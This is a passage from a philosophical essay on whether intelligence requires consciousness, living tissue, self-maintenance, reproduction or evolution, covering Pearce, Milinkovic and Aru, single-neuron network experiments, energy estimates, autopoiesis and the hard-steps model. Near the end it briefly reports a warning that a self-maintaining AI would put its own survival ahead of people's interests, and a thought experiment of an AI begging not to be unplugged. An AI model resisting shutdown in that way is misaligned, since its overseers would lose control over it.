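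One of Pearce's two arguments connecting unified experience to intelligence is about performance. He thinks that binding lets animals track many objects in a fast-changing environment, and that this task would take any classical computer impossibly long. As evidence, he cites people with brain damage who can see only one object at a time, or cannot see motion, and who have great trouble coping. He also compares AlphaDog, a four-legged robot of the time, unfavorably with a bumblebee.

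The patients' difficulties don't settle the matter, because their brain damage disrupts both visual processing and the experience of seeing, and we can't tell which loss causes the difficulties. Other patients, who have blindsight, report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can point to objects there far more often than chance would predict. They do worse than people with normal sight, so experience may still contribute something, but these cases show that some visual ability can survive without reported experience.

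Pearce's argument from robots is weaker now than it was in 2012. Driverless cars use classical chips to track several vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians at once, in real time. Their software has to combine colour, shape and motion into a single record for each object. Whether or not this amounts to unified experience, it does what Pearce thought required unified experience, at least on roads. He could point to less orderly settings where animals still have the advantage, though he says his argument "isn't decisive" and recommends agnosticism about whether robots will ever match us in most open settings.

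Pearce also argues that general intelligence requires experience. His six requirements for what he calls full-spectrum superintelligence include a unified self, insight into other minds, a sense of what matters and the ability to reason within many different states of consciousness. Only the sixth, the kind of ability that IQ tests measure, has clearly benefited from faster computers. He argues that a being without experience would be ignorant of a fundamental feature of the world, and that calling it generally intelligent would be like calling a person intelligent who could never grasp basic arithmetic.

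Someone who couldn't grasp arithmetic would fail at physics, accounting and carpentry, because we use arithmetic in nearly everything. But a person blind from birth, who will never know what red looks like, can be an excellent physicist and can even study how other people see colour. A machine without experience would lack far more than a blind person does, but Pearce still needs to show that this would spoil its work in engineering or long-range planning as well as its work on consciousness. He argues that experience must have effects, since it causes us to talk about it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that only experience could have those effects.

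Some critics tell Pearce that a universal computer can calculate whatever a brain can. He answers that it can also factor a 1,500-digit number, but not in a useful amount of time. This would be a good answer if brains were quantum computers, because the time needed to simulate a quantum computer on a classical one can grow exponentially with the quantum computer's size, but there is currently no good evidence that they are. Engineers can also build quantum computers out of superconducting metal, so Pearce would have to explain why only living tissue can have the right quantum states.

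Even if intelligence requires consciousness, it doesn't follow that machines can never be intelligent, unless there is a separate reason to think they can't be conscious. If a machine reasoned and learned across many domains as well as we do, the natural inference from this requirement would be that it was conscious. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) treat intelligence and consciousness as independent in principle, but they find that the features general intelligence needs overlap closely with those that theories associate with consciousness. They suggest that, on some theories, AI systems may become stronger candidates for consciousness as they become more capable.

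### Continuous processes at many scales

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru offer a reason of that kind in *On biological and artificial consciousness* (2026), where they defend a position they call biological computationalism. They agree that brains compute, but deny that one can separate the computation from the tissue that does it. According to Closer To Truth's *Malinkovic and Aru's Biological Computationalism*, they hold that physical and energetic properties of living matter are part of what makes its computations capable of supporting consciousness. They emphasise three features:

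- **Hybrid dynamics.** Nerve impulses are discrete events, but they occur within chemical and electrical fields that vary continuously. The impulses change the fields, and the fields affect later impulses.
- **Inseparable scales.** Events in molecules, cells and whole regions constantly affect one another. A laptop has a clean boundary between its program and its circuits, which is why the same program runs on many different chips. A brain has no such boundary.
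- **Energy limits.** A brain has little energy to spend, and this has shaped how it processes information and learns.

Research in Estonia (2026) describes Milinkovic and Aru's theory as shifting researchers' search from the right program to the right kind of computing matter. Neuroscience News' *Consciousness May Require a New Kind of Computation* explains that this matter need not be alive, as long as it computes in the same hybrid, inseparable and energy-limited way as neural tissue. The article also accepts that digital systems can become more capable, so the theory is compatible with a highly intelligent digital machine that has no consciousness.

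A summary on the blog New Savanna (2025) applies the idea more widely, to "truly mind-like cognition", and someone could turn it into an argument about intelligence. SelfAwarePatterns' *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025) asks why these features should matter for consciousness when they don't for other functions of the nervous system, such as controlling movement. The same question would apply to intelligence. The neurons that move an arm are as wet, continuous and short of energy as any others, yet digital controllers move robot arms quite well. To show that reasoning is different, one would have to find something in it that depends on continuous quantities in a way that movement doesn't.

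One candidate is precision. A digital computer stores each quantity with a limited number of digits, while a voltage can in principle take any of infinitely many values. But noise limits how much use a brain can make of them. Suppose that the voltage across a neuron's membrane varies over a range of 100 millivolts, and that random fluctuations blur it by half a millivolt. Then the rest of the cell can distinguish only about 200 levels, and the number of binary digits needed to record the level is

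$$\log_2\left(\frac{100\ \text{mV}}{0.5\ \text{mV}}\right) = \log_2 200 \approx 7.6$$

so eight digits are enough. Ordinary computers routinely use 32 or 64. Any finer differences in the voltage are smaller than the noise, and an animal whose reasoning depended on them would reason unreliably. A simulation can imitate the noise itself with random numbers. Membranes also take time to change their voltage, so a simulation can update it in short steps without losing anything important.

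The reply from noise covers how precise each number in a simulation must be, but not how many numbers the simulation needs. Chemical concentrations vary from place to place, and if the scales really are inseparable, a simulation can't simply ignore the small ones. Engineers have a similar problem with turbulent air, where tiny eddies affect large ones. They usually calculate the large eddies and use an approximate rule for the average effect of the rest, which works well enough to design aircraft. Researchers would have to try the same approach on neural tissue to find out whether it preserves reasoning.

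### One neuron as a deep network

Artificial neural networks consist of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on a result. A real neuron does more than that, as Cao stresses. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London asked how many layers of these units it would take to do the same job as one neuron.

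The researchers started from an existing computer model of a large neuron from layer 5 of the rat cortex. The model divides the cell's branches into 639 segments, and they gave each segment one excitatory and one inhibitory input, 1,278 in all. They sent random patterns of signals to these inputs and used the model's equations to calculate the voltage in the cell body and when the cell fired. Then they trained artificial neural networks of various sizes to predict these results, millisecond by millisecond, from the inputs alone.

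Matching one neuron well took a network of between five and eight layers. One successful network had seven layers of 128 units each, or 896 units in total. Given a random millisecond when the cell fired and another when it didn't, this network assigns the higher probability of firing to the first about 99 per cent of the time. It also handled input patterns quite unlike those in its training.

Most of the complexity came from NMDA receptors, which let current into a neuron only when a chemical signal arrives and the membrane voltage is already raised. As a result, several inputs close together on a branch have a much larger effect than the same inputs spread out. Without these receptors in the model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

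The experiment partly supports the critics. It shows that counting each neuron as one artificial unit greatly underestimates a brain's computing power, and the reason is chemical, as Cao would expect. But it also shows that digital hardware can reproduce the chemistry's effect on the cell's output without reproducing the chemistry itself. The experiment's network was larger than necessary. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (Spieler et al., 2023) matched the same simulated cell with fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, where the earlier network had used millions, by giving an artificial neuron a few slowly fading memories, which suits the way a real neuron accumulates signals.

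Both groups imitated a computer simulation of a neuron. The simulation left out the surrounding glial cells, the diffusion of nitric oxide, and the changes that learning makes to a neuron's connections. If real neurons do something essential that the simulation leaves out, these experiments could not have detected it.

### The argument from energy

In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), Paul Thagard argues that functionalists overlook the energy that thinking uses. Any real system needs energy to process information, and both the amount it needs and the way it gets that energy depend on its material. Thagard concludes that information processing isn't independent of the material that carries it out.

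To say that calculation "depends" on its material can mean that it requires some material and energy, or that it requires one particular material. Functionalists accept the first claim and deny the second. A difference in energy use doesn't refute them, because a material that uses more energy may still perform the same calculation.

Physics sets the same minimum energy for computation in neurons and silicon. Rolf Landauer derived this limit in 1961: erasing one binary digit at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One arithmetic operation on an AI processor takes over a hundred million times as much. Part of the difference is unavoidable because each operation involves erasing many digits, but engineers could still make processors much more efficient.

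Whether a brain uses less energy than an AI system depends on what one counts. Cooper Elsworth and colleagues at Google, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025), reported that a median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, including cooling and idle machines. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 43 seconds. If a person would need longer than that to write the answer, the machine uses less energy than the person's brain. A median prompt is probably an easy one, though, and a long piece of reasoning would take much more energy. Elsworth and colleagues also reported that the energy used by a median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in a year.

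Training a large language model can take far more energy than a human brain uses while growing up. Meta reports that training Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, took 30.84 million processor-hours on chips rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, roughly 6,000 times the 3,500 or so that a brain uses in its first 20 years. But a person starts life with a brain that evolution has already shaped, and nobody can copy what one person has learned into a million others, as a company can with a trained model.

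Ratios like these show that digital intelligence may be expensive. Expense would become a practical bar if the cheapest method that worked needed more energy than anyone could supply, or ran too slowly to keep up with events. The single-neuron experiments allow a rough estimate of how near we are to that point. A human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Suppose that each needs an artificial network with ten million weights, which the computer applies once every millisecond:

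$$1.6\times10^{10} \times 10^{7} \times 10^{3} = 1.6\times10^{20}\ \text{multiplications per second}$$

A 700-watt Nvidia H100 processor can do about 5 × 10¹⁴ of these operations per second at best, so the job would take about 320,000 processors and 220 megawatts. That is about eleven million times the power a brain uses, though a large power station could supply it. With 10,000 weights per neuron, as in Spieler and colleagues' version, the total falls to about 320 processors and 220 kilowatts. Both estimates are too low because they leave out learning, the signals between processors and everything the simulated cell lacked.

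If those omissions turned out to multiply the larger figure by 20,000, running one cortex would take more electricity than the whole world generates, and Thagard's argument would be a strong objection to plans to copy brains in this way. Cao's molecule-by-molecule simulation would take far more. But this is the energy needed to imitate neurons. To rule out intelligent machines on energy grounds, someone would have to show that no method using less energy can reason, plan and learn as well as a brain does, and comparing power use can't show that.

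## The view that only a living, self-maintaining system can be intelligent

Living things spend much of their energy rebuilding themselves, and some biologists and philosophers think intelligence depends on this. They can accept that a machine might calculate as well as a brain, but they think intelligence requires having goals of one's own, and they deny that a machine's calculations would serve any such goals.

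### A cell that makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term autopoiesis in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system continuously produces its own parts and the boundary that holds them together. A car factory is not autopoietic, because it produces cars and other firms produce its walls and machines.

The usual example is a single free-living cell. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, describes three processes that sustain one another:

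1. The cell's metabolism turns nutrients into proteins, fats and nucleic acids such as DNA.
2. The proteins fold into their working shapes and the fats assemble into a membrane, which happens only if chemical conditions inside the cell are right.
3. Proteins in the membrane keep the conditions right by controlling what enters and leaves.

Without the membrane, the chemicals would drift apart and metabolism would stop. Without metabolism, there would be nothing to make the membrane from.

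Maturana and Varela defined autopoiesis by how processes depend on one another, regardless of what the system is made of. In 1974, with Ricardo Uribe, they published a computer simulation of it. A catalyst on a grid joins small particles into links, which form a closed chain around it. Links decay at random and leave gaps in the chain. Small particles can pass through the chain but links can't, so new links build up inside and fill the gaps. Critics can object that nothing in the computer itself depends on the chain, and the same objection comes up whenever someone proposes a self-maintaining program.

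### From needs to goals

The argument from self-maintenance to intelligence has five premises:

1. An autopoietic system must keep working to stay in existence, and it perishes if it fails.
2. It therefore has needs.
3. Its needs make some things good for it and others bad, so things matter to it.
4. Only a system to which things matter has goals of its own.
5. Intelligence requires goals of one's own.

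If the system must be autopoietic for things to matter to it, it follows that only an autopoietic system can be intelligent.

In *Mind in Life* (2007), the philosopher Evan Thompson argues that things matter to an organism because it is alive. A bacterium swims towards sugar, for example, but sugar is food only because the bacterium's metabolism can use it. Thompson calls this relation to the surroundings "sense-making" and regards it as the simplest form of mind. He builds on Hans Jonas, who argued in 1966 that an organism does not depend on any particular matter, since matter constantly passes through it, but always needs new matter.

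Maturana and Varela originally rejected the idea that living systems have purposes, holding that observers merely describe them as if they did, though Varela later changed his mind. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo identified another difficulty. A system either produces itself or falls apart, so autopoiesis alone can't make one situation better than another for a system that is still intact. The organism must also detect when it is nearing breakdown and act to prevent it. A bacterium does this by tumbling and setting off in a new direction when sugar becomes scarcer. A candle flame also sustains itself for a while, but it can't move to find more wax.

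Thompson accepts Di Paolo's addition, but the addition makes the role of self-production less clear. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger also detects trouble and corrects it, though it makes none of its own parts. Defenders can say that running down the battery isn't bad *for the robot*, because the robot will still be there when someone recharges it.

Bruiger argues that intelligence depends on things mattering to the system, and he calls the ultimate referent of intelligence "necessarily biological". A trainer can reward a dog with a biscuit because the dog already wants food. When a programmer "rewards" a program, a number goes up, and Bruiger thinks this makes no difference to the program because it has nothing to gain or lose. He concludes that such a program is a tool, and that its goals and intelligence belong to its programmer.

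In people, though, goals are only loosely connected to survival. Someone who composes chess problems in the evenings has a goal of her own that does nothing to keep her alive. People also fast for a cause or volunteer for dangerous rescues. Bruiger himself remarks that a conscious person's tasks need not be those of the biological organism. Even if such goals arise only in a being that first had needs, as he could argue, it would not follow that a system must keep maintaining itself to have goals.

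### Having a goal and being good at reaching it

The premise that intelligence requires goals of one's own is the most relevant to machines. A defence lawyer may dislike her client and think he is guilty, and still find the flaw in the evidence that gets him acquitted. She uses her own ingenuity to achieve her client's goal. Bruiger could reply that she also has goals of her own, such as earning a fee, but that explains why she took the case and not how she found the flaw.

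His claim that a tool's intelligence belongs to its programmer has a similar problem. None of the engineers who built Deep Blue could play chess at its level. They deserve credit for the machine, as a teacher deserves some credit for a brilliant pupil, but if its ability had been theirs, they could have played that well without it.

Goals can also exist with very little ability. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, distinguishes intelligence from agency, by which he means making independent and self-interested decisions. Bacteria and slime moulds had agency long before anything had a brain. He adds that intelligence "does not in itself motivate behavior", so a very intelligent system might have no aims except those people gave it.

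Despite his talk of tools, Bruiger leaves open whether general intelligence is a skill that a tool could have or something only agents are capable of. He suspects that a system able to pursue any goal, but with none of its own, may be a contradiction in terms.

One argument for this view is that the world contains far more detail than any system can consider, and an organism's needs determine which details are relevant. But an assigned goal can do this too. If a robot's task is to open a coconut, sharp edges are relevant and the colour of the walls isn't. A robot assigned to keep a hospital supplied for ten years would have to set itself thousands of smaller goals and drop many of them when circumstances changed. It wouldn't decide whether to care about the hospital, but people don't choose their most basic concerns either. Nobody decides to find pain unpleasant, and biologists usually trace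 such concerns to natural selection.

### Uses that nobody can list in advance

A bolder claim is that a machine without its own goals would also be less *able*. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give a detailed argument for it. They use the psychologist James Gibson's term "affordance" for something the surroundings offer an agent, for good or ill. A step affords climbing, for example, and a locked door prevents entry. The argument goes as follows:

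1. General intelligence requires finding and using new affordances. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it there.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block is for driving a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight, a wine rack (with the bottles in its cylinders) or a tool for cracking coconuts.
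3. Nobody can deduce one use from another. A paperweight has to be heavy, and this says nothing about whether it has a hard corner.
4. Organisms find new uses because they have goals and see objects in relation to them.
5. An algorithm works by deduction from objects, properties and actions that its designers have fixed, explicitly or implicitly. Roli and colleagues call this its ontology.
6. An algorithm therefore can't find a truly new use, so it can't have general intelligence.

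Roli and colleagues compare a program to a set of Lego bricks, which fit together in an enormous number of ways. A child with sticky tape and a knife can also join the bricks in ways they weren't designed for, and nobody could list all of those. The researchers also conclude that no algorithm could do everything an organism does. If correct, this would refute the premise that a program can simulate a brain closely enough to preserve its competence.

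The premise about algorithms is a fair description of traditional planning programs. Their programmers write down that engine blocks have hard corners, that coconuts are breakable and that hard corners break breakable things, and the program works out the rest. But it doesn't describe learning systems well. Suppose a robot has a camera with a million pixels, each of which records red, green and blue at 256 levels. The number of possible images is

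$$256^{3{,}000{,}000} \approx 10^{7{,}200{,}000}$$

The set of images that a robot's camera can produce is fixed before the robot is switched on, but it includes a picture of every use of an engine block that could ever take place in front of the camera. The English alphabet is also fixed, yet nobody can list the novels that people will write with it. Animals, too, have a fixed range of signals that their eyes can send and movements that their muscles can make. A system's possible inputs and outputs can therefore be fixed while most of what they include remains to be discovered.

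Saying that a learning system only deduces is also misleading. The computer follows its rules exactly, but what it learns about coconuts depends on what happened when it dropped one, which isn't in the rules.

An experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell reported in 2002 comes close to a direct counterexample. Their program wired up transistors on a real circuit board, scored each circuit on how well it produced a steady oscillation, and made new variants of the best ones. Some of the winning circuits used the metal tracks on the board as an aerial and amplified radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating their own oscillation. Nothing in the program specified that the tracks could serve as an aerial or that radio signals were present.

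Roli and colleagues say that in deep learning, in which a program adjusts a large artificial neural network to fit data, designers always choose the measure of success. That reply would also apply here, since Bird and Layzell chose theirs. But it is about who set the goal, while the premise was about what an algorithm can *find*. If an algorithm can find new uses once it has a goal, the argument from affordances adds nothing to Bruiger's claim that intelligence requires goals of one's own.

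Their better objection concerns search. They imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. Moving at random, it might discover that the block is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that this discovery was progress and that pushing the block to the left was not. If the task takes several steps and only the last one brings success, they think the robot has to rely on luck. A simple calculation supports their worry. With six steps and 20 options at each, a robot choosing at random would need about 20⁶, or 64 million, attempts on average.

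However, a robot doesn't have to choose at random if it has already learned elsewhere that hard things break brittle ones. *World Models and Predictive Coding for Cognitive and Developmental Robotics* (2023), a survey of the field, explains that robots can learn affordances as part of a world model, which predicts the results of their actions. The robot can then compare plans before it moves. The survey lists extracting meaningful objects from raw sensor data among the challenges, so roboticists do face a real difficulty. But the difficulty is in searching efficiently, which animals also struggle with, and most animals would never get the coconut open.

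Roli and colleagues also say that an AI's inputs entirely determine its outputs, and that the history of its internal organisation contributes nothing. A commenter in the online discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a trained network's weights are such a history. The commenter is right, since two networks with different training can respond differently to the same input. The network's history still differs from an organism's, because the network never had to keep itself in existence.

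The conclusion about computability is weaker than it first appears. Roli and colleagues compare it to Gödel's theorem and grant that statements about numbers that a formal theory can neither prove nor disprove are "exceedingly rare in practice". They add that one can always extend a formal model of an organism to cover a behaviour it missed, although the process never ends. A learning system that kept extending its own model might therefore be highly competent at every stage, even though its knowledge, like ours, would never be complete.

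### Algorithmic mimicry

Jaeger develops the argument further on his own and proposes replacing the name "artificial intelligence" with "algorithmic mimicry". He accepts that algorithms outperform people at chess, complicated scheduling and long proofs, but he places these tasks in a "small world", where every problem is well defined. Organisms, he argues, live in a "large world", where information is scarce and often misleading, and where they must work out what a problem is before they can solve it.

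A program that drives a car using a camera seems to be in the large world too, because it has to cope with the same fog and unpredictable pedestrians as a human driver. Jaeger answers that such a program has contact with the world only through sensors and codes that people designed, whereas an organism grows its own. But the eyes an organism grows also translate light into a limited code. Human eyes have three types of colour receptor and don't register most ultraviolet light, which bees can see. Jaeger also writes that a purely syntactic system contains no double meanings, which is hard to reconcile with language models' ability to explain puns.

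Jaeger also argues, much as Milinkovic and Aru do for brains, that a cell has no separable program. Its genes specify the enzymes that read the genes, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions that the whole cell maintains. Learning in brains is similar, in that forming a lasting memory usually requires neurons to make new proteins. A computer makes a lasting change by overwriting stored numbers. Jaeger is right that these are very different processes, but to show that the difference limits intelligence, he would need to identify an ability that only the cell's way of changing can produce.

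Calling a system's behaviour "mimicry" doesn't show that the system lacks intelligence. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) warns that the term can presuppose that nothing beyond imitation is going on. It adds that a system that mimics a capacity could be more useful than one that has it.

### Seth's case concerns consciousness

The neuroscientist Anil Seth also connects the mind with life, but his thesis is about consciousness. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Seth (2025) argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms and that computation isn't a sufficient basis for it. He starts by asking whether AI systems could be "not only intelligent, but also conscious", which treats the two as separate. He thinks artificial consciousness is unlikely on the present course but would be more plausible if AI became more like a brain or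 a living thing. He conceded to Nautilus that he might be wrong to think that simulating a brain on today's computers would not create a conscious system.

According to Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, Seth argues that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of the brain would have to include metabolism too. This resembles Cao's argument about chemistry and would limit machine intelligence only on the same condition. Even for consciousness, it is unclear how far such features separate the living from the non-living. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner argues that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

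Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), in *Position*, go further than Seth and claim that only autopoietic living things can be conscious subjects. They imagine an AI that imitates human emotion perfectly and begs people not to unplug it. They think unplugging it would be permissible because it would be a "functional mimic" that experiences nothing. Their thought experiment therefore allows a lifeless machine to match human behaviour. Like Seth's thesis, theirs could be true even if machines reasoned better than any person.

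### Whether intelligence requires reproduction

Autopoiesis concerns a single organism's survival, whereas Yeralan's conjecture that human-like intelligence requires reproduction rests on what he calls the ultimate goal of biological systems. His unreviewed editorial argues that artificial systems take no part in Darwinian evolution because they can't copy themselves without human help. It also argues that people tend to keep technologies that help them survive and have children, while others remain curiosities, like kaleidoscopes. Both points concern how long a kind of machine is likely to last, but Yeralan extends the idea to intelligence and consciousness without separately arguing that a machine that can't reproduce would think less well.

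If a system had to reproduce to be intelligent, sterile animals and childless people such as Isaac Newton would not be intelligent. Mules are almost always sterile, but when Leanne Proops, Faith Burden and Britta Osthaus compared how well mules, horses and donkeys learned to choose the correct one of two symbols in 2009, the mules did best. Workers in some ant species have no ovaries, but they find food and lead other ants to it.

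Yeralan could say that the requirement applies to ancestors, since the mule's parents reproduced, as did Newton's. The requirement would then concern a system's origin, to which reproduction could contribute through natural selection over many generations.

Machines can in principle reproduce anyway. Yeralan cites the mathematician John von Neumann beside his statement that artificial systems are unable to self-replicate, but von Neumann showed how one could. His design, from the late 1940s, has three parts and a tape:

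1. A constructor reads a description on the tape and builds the machine it describes.
2. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor and then the copier, and attaches the new tape to the new machine.

If the tape describes these three parts, the machine builds a second one that can do the same. The copier can duplicate the tape without a description of it, so the tape doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another description, and so on forever. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it for their offspring. Von Neumann worked out this design before anyone knew the structure of DNA.

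He developed the design in detail on an abstract grid, where materials and energy never run out. A physical version would have to gather both, which is much harder. But the design shows that reproduction is possible without life or intelligence. It also suggests a test of Yeralan's conjecture. If engineers gave a chess computer the ability to build a copy of itself, it would play exactly as well as before.

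### Machines that could perish

If Bruiger is right that intelligence requires needs, engineers could try to build machines that have them. Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed this in *Homeostasis and Soft Robotics in the Design of Feeling Machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the regulation that keeps an organism's internal state, such as its temperature, within the limits it can survive. Man and Damasio suggested giving robots soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors, and the task of keeping themselves in working order. Events would then be good or bad for the robot, and it could use this to evaluate its choices.

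Man, Damasio and Hartmut Neven tested part of the idea in software in *Need Is All You Need* (2022). They trained neural networks to recognise images of digits or clothes, and let what a network saw change its own learning rate. Recognising an image correctly helped the network to regulate itself. When the experimenters kept changing which label went with which image, these vulnerable networks adapted better than ordinary ones, and their advantage was greatest when the changes were fastest. This is some evidence that having something at stake can improve learning. But the ordinary networks also learned, so vulnerability was not necessary for learning.

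A strict defender of autopoiesis would say that these networks had no real needs, because someone could pause the program and nothing would be lost. In *Life as Plasmas*, Hinrichs, Albarracin and colleagues (2026) therefore look for self-maintenance in physical matter, specifically in dusty plasmas, which are electrically charged gases containing tiny grains of dust. The grains repel one another, but a steady flow of ions and electrons through the gas can also make them attract one another and form strings and spirals. According to Hinrichs and colleagues, these structures channel the flow that holds them together, and the grains scatter if it stops.

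Hinrichs and colleagues don't claim that dusty plasmas are alive. In the laboratory, the plasma depends on a voltage that the experimenters supply, and its structures pass on no inherited information. A population of self-copying computer programs, by contrast, has heredity but doesn't physically maintain itself. Hinrichs and colleagues also tried to measure self-maintenance by comparing two simulated patterns, one driven from outside and one that sustains itself. Two of their three measures separated the patterns in the opposite direction from their prediction, and the third barely separated them. They therefore claim no measured difference in self-maintenance, and it remains uncertain how to test a machine for it.

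Some living things can be paused, as machines can. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco reported that they had trained tiny worms to respond to a smell, cooled them to a glass-like state in which metabolism stops, and then revived them. The worms still remembered the smell. If things can matter to a worm before and after such a pause, the fact that a machine can be paused doesn't show that nothing matters to it while it runs.

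Hinrichs and colleagues say it would count against their view if a digital system on ordinary hardware reached human-level cognition without using a prohibitive amount of energy, because this would show that this kind of physical self-maintenance is unnecessary. Their position is easier to test than Bruiger's, since he can attribute any tool's achievements to its makers.

Giving machines needs may be unwise even if it is possible. Bruiger warns that an agent that had to protect its own existence would put its interests ahead of ours, and recommends building powerful tools instead. Hossaini fears that machines able to fuel and copy themselves could spread like an invasive species even if they weren't especially clever. He proposes engineering standards that would stop machines from taking energy directly from their surroundings.

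A self-maintaining system need not be carbon-based. Jaeger writes that the difference between living and non-living matter is "one of organization rather than composition", and Hinrichs and colleagues say that life depends on a continuous flow of energy but not on carbon chemistry. Jaeger does expect that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biological laboratory, because cells already make themselves and no available hardware does. Bruiger adds that a machine might need parts that repair and reorganise themselves, as an animal's cells do. Building such a machine would be very hard, but a silicon machine that maintained itself would meet the requirement as fully as a bacterium does. Its designers would still have to make it able to reason and plan, since bacteria maintain themselves without doing either.

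## The view that higher intelligence must evolve and has a natural ceiling

Natural selection turned the descendants of single cells into animals that reason and plan. Some philosophers think a history of selection is part of what makes an internal state a thought. Some scientists think evolution reached human intelligence only by extraordinary luck, and one writer argues that it cannot go any higher.

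### Whether thoughts need a history of selection

A belief is about something, and it can be wrong. Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) explains both features by natural selection. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, since animals have hearts today because pumping helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. A heart that stops pumping still has that function, which is why we call it faulty.

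Millikan treats internal states the same way. A frog flicks out its tongue when a small dark thing moves past. The brain state that triggers the tongue exists because it helped earlier frogs catch food. On her theory, it therefore represents food, and it is false when the small dark thing is a lead pellet. A state with no such history wouldn't represent anything, so it couldn't be true or false.

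The test case is Swampman, whom Donald Davidson introduced in 1987. Lightning destroys Davidson as he stands in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact copy of him. The copy walks home, greets his friends and starts writing philosophy. Davidson thought that the copy wouldn't recognise anyone and that its words would mean nothing, because it had no past dealings with people and things. His argument didn't depend on the copy's lack of an evolutionary history, but Millikan's theory implies the same conclusion.

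Many philosophers find that verdict hard to believe and count it against the theory. Millikan can reply that she is explaining what thoughts are in the real world, where there are no swampmen. But anyone who uses her theory to deny that machines can be intelligent must also deny that Swampman is intelligent, even though he could pass any exam that Davidson could.

Machines also differ from Swampman in having a history. Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning can give a state its content within one lifetime. Suppose a rat gets food if it presses a bar when a tone sounds. A brain state that responds to the tone comes to control the pressing *because* it indicates the tone. Training a neural network has similar results. Part of a network may respond to wheels because doing so reduced the network's errors in recognising cars. We can then say it misfires when it responds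 to a round table.

Training arguably isn't selection, because the usual method calculates a small change to each weight and makes it, without keeping the best of several competing variants. This doesn't matter on Dretske's account, which requires for content only that a state acquired its role because of what it indicates. Circuits like Bird and Layzell's, which a program bred by variation and selection, would meet a requirement for competing variants too. Hannun (2021), in *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, adds that AI research contains a slow form of evolution, because designs that work persist from one research paper to the next.

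### The hard-steps model

Evolution might matter for a more practical reason, if producing intelligence took so much luck that nobody could expect to repeat it. The physicist Brandon Carter argued for this in 1983. Humans appeared nearly five billion years after the Earth formed, and the Sun's stable life is about ten billion years. Carter saw no connection between the speed of evolution and the lifespan of a star, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if intelligence typically took about as long to evolve as a star lasts. If it typically took much less time, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth. He concluded that it typically takes far longer, and that we live on one of the rare planets where intelligence evolved while the star was still stable.

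Carter blamed the delay on a few hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition so improbable that its expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of a planet. In the simplest version of the model, *n* hard steps must happen in a fixed order within a habitable window of length *T*. Once a step becomes possible, it has a constant chance per year, λ, of happening. The probability that a planet completes all of them in time is then roughly

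$$P \approx \frac{\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_n\, T^n}{n!}$$

Each λ*T* is approximately the chance that one step would happen during the window if nothing had to come before it. Dividing by *n*! accounts for the steps having to happen in one particular order. The chance of success is proportional to *T*ⁿ, so with four hard steps, doubling the window makes success 16 times as likely.

On planets that succeed, the steps fall in the window like *n* points dropped at random on a line. The points divide the line into *n* + 1 gaps, each averaging *T*/(*n* + 1) in length, including the gap between the last step and the end of the window.

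Suppose that the Earth has been habitable for four billion years and has one billion left. Then *T* is five billion years, and if the time left is a typical gap,

$$\frac{5}{n+1} = 1, \quad \text{so} \quad n = 4$$

If each step has an expected waiting time of 50 billion years, λ*T* is 0.1, and *P* is about 0.1⁴/24, or four in a million. On the few planets where all four steps happen, they would be about a billion years apart on average. Watson (2008) also gave four as the best guess for the number of steps, with an upper limit of about ten.

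Hanson (1998) pointed out in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* that the average gap doesn't depend on how hard the steps are. He imagined people with one hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only from people who open all five in time. In their reports, the two easy locks take about their usual times, but the other three each take around a quarter of an hour. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* that the same would be true of a lock that normally took a million years. The early appearance of life on Earth is therefore weak evidence that life starts easily.

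The model also limits how many hard steps could have occurred. In the example, the chance that all *n* steps fall in the first four-fifths of the window is 0.8ⁿ, which is 21 per cent for seven steps but about two in ten billion for a hundred.

### Which steps, and whether they were hard

Carter at first proposed just two hard steps, the origin of the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Scientists later estimated that the Earth will stay habitable for only another one or two billion years, which leaves room for more steps, and Carter returned to the subject in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, compared eight published lists and found these candidates most often:

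- the origin of life (all eight lists)
- humans, or intelligence like ours (all eight)
- eukaryotes, whose complex cells have a nucleus (six)
- photosynthesis that releases oxygen (five)
- multicellular animals (four)

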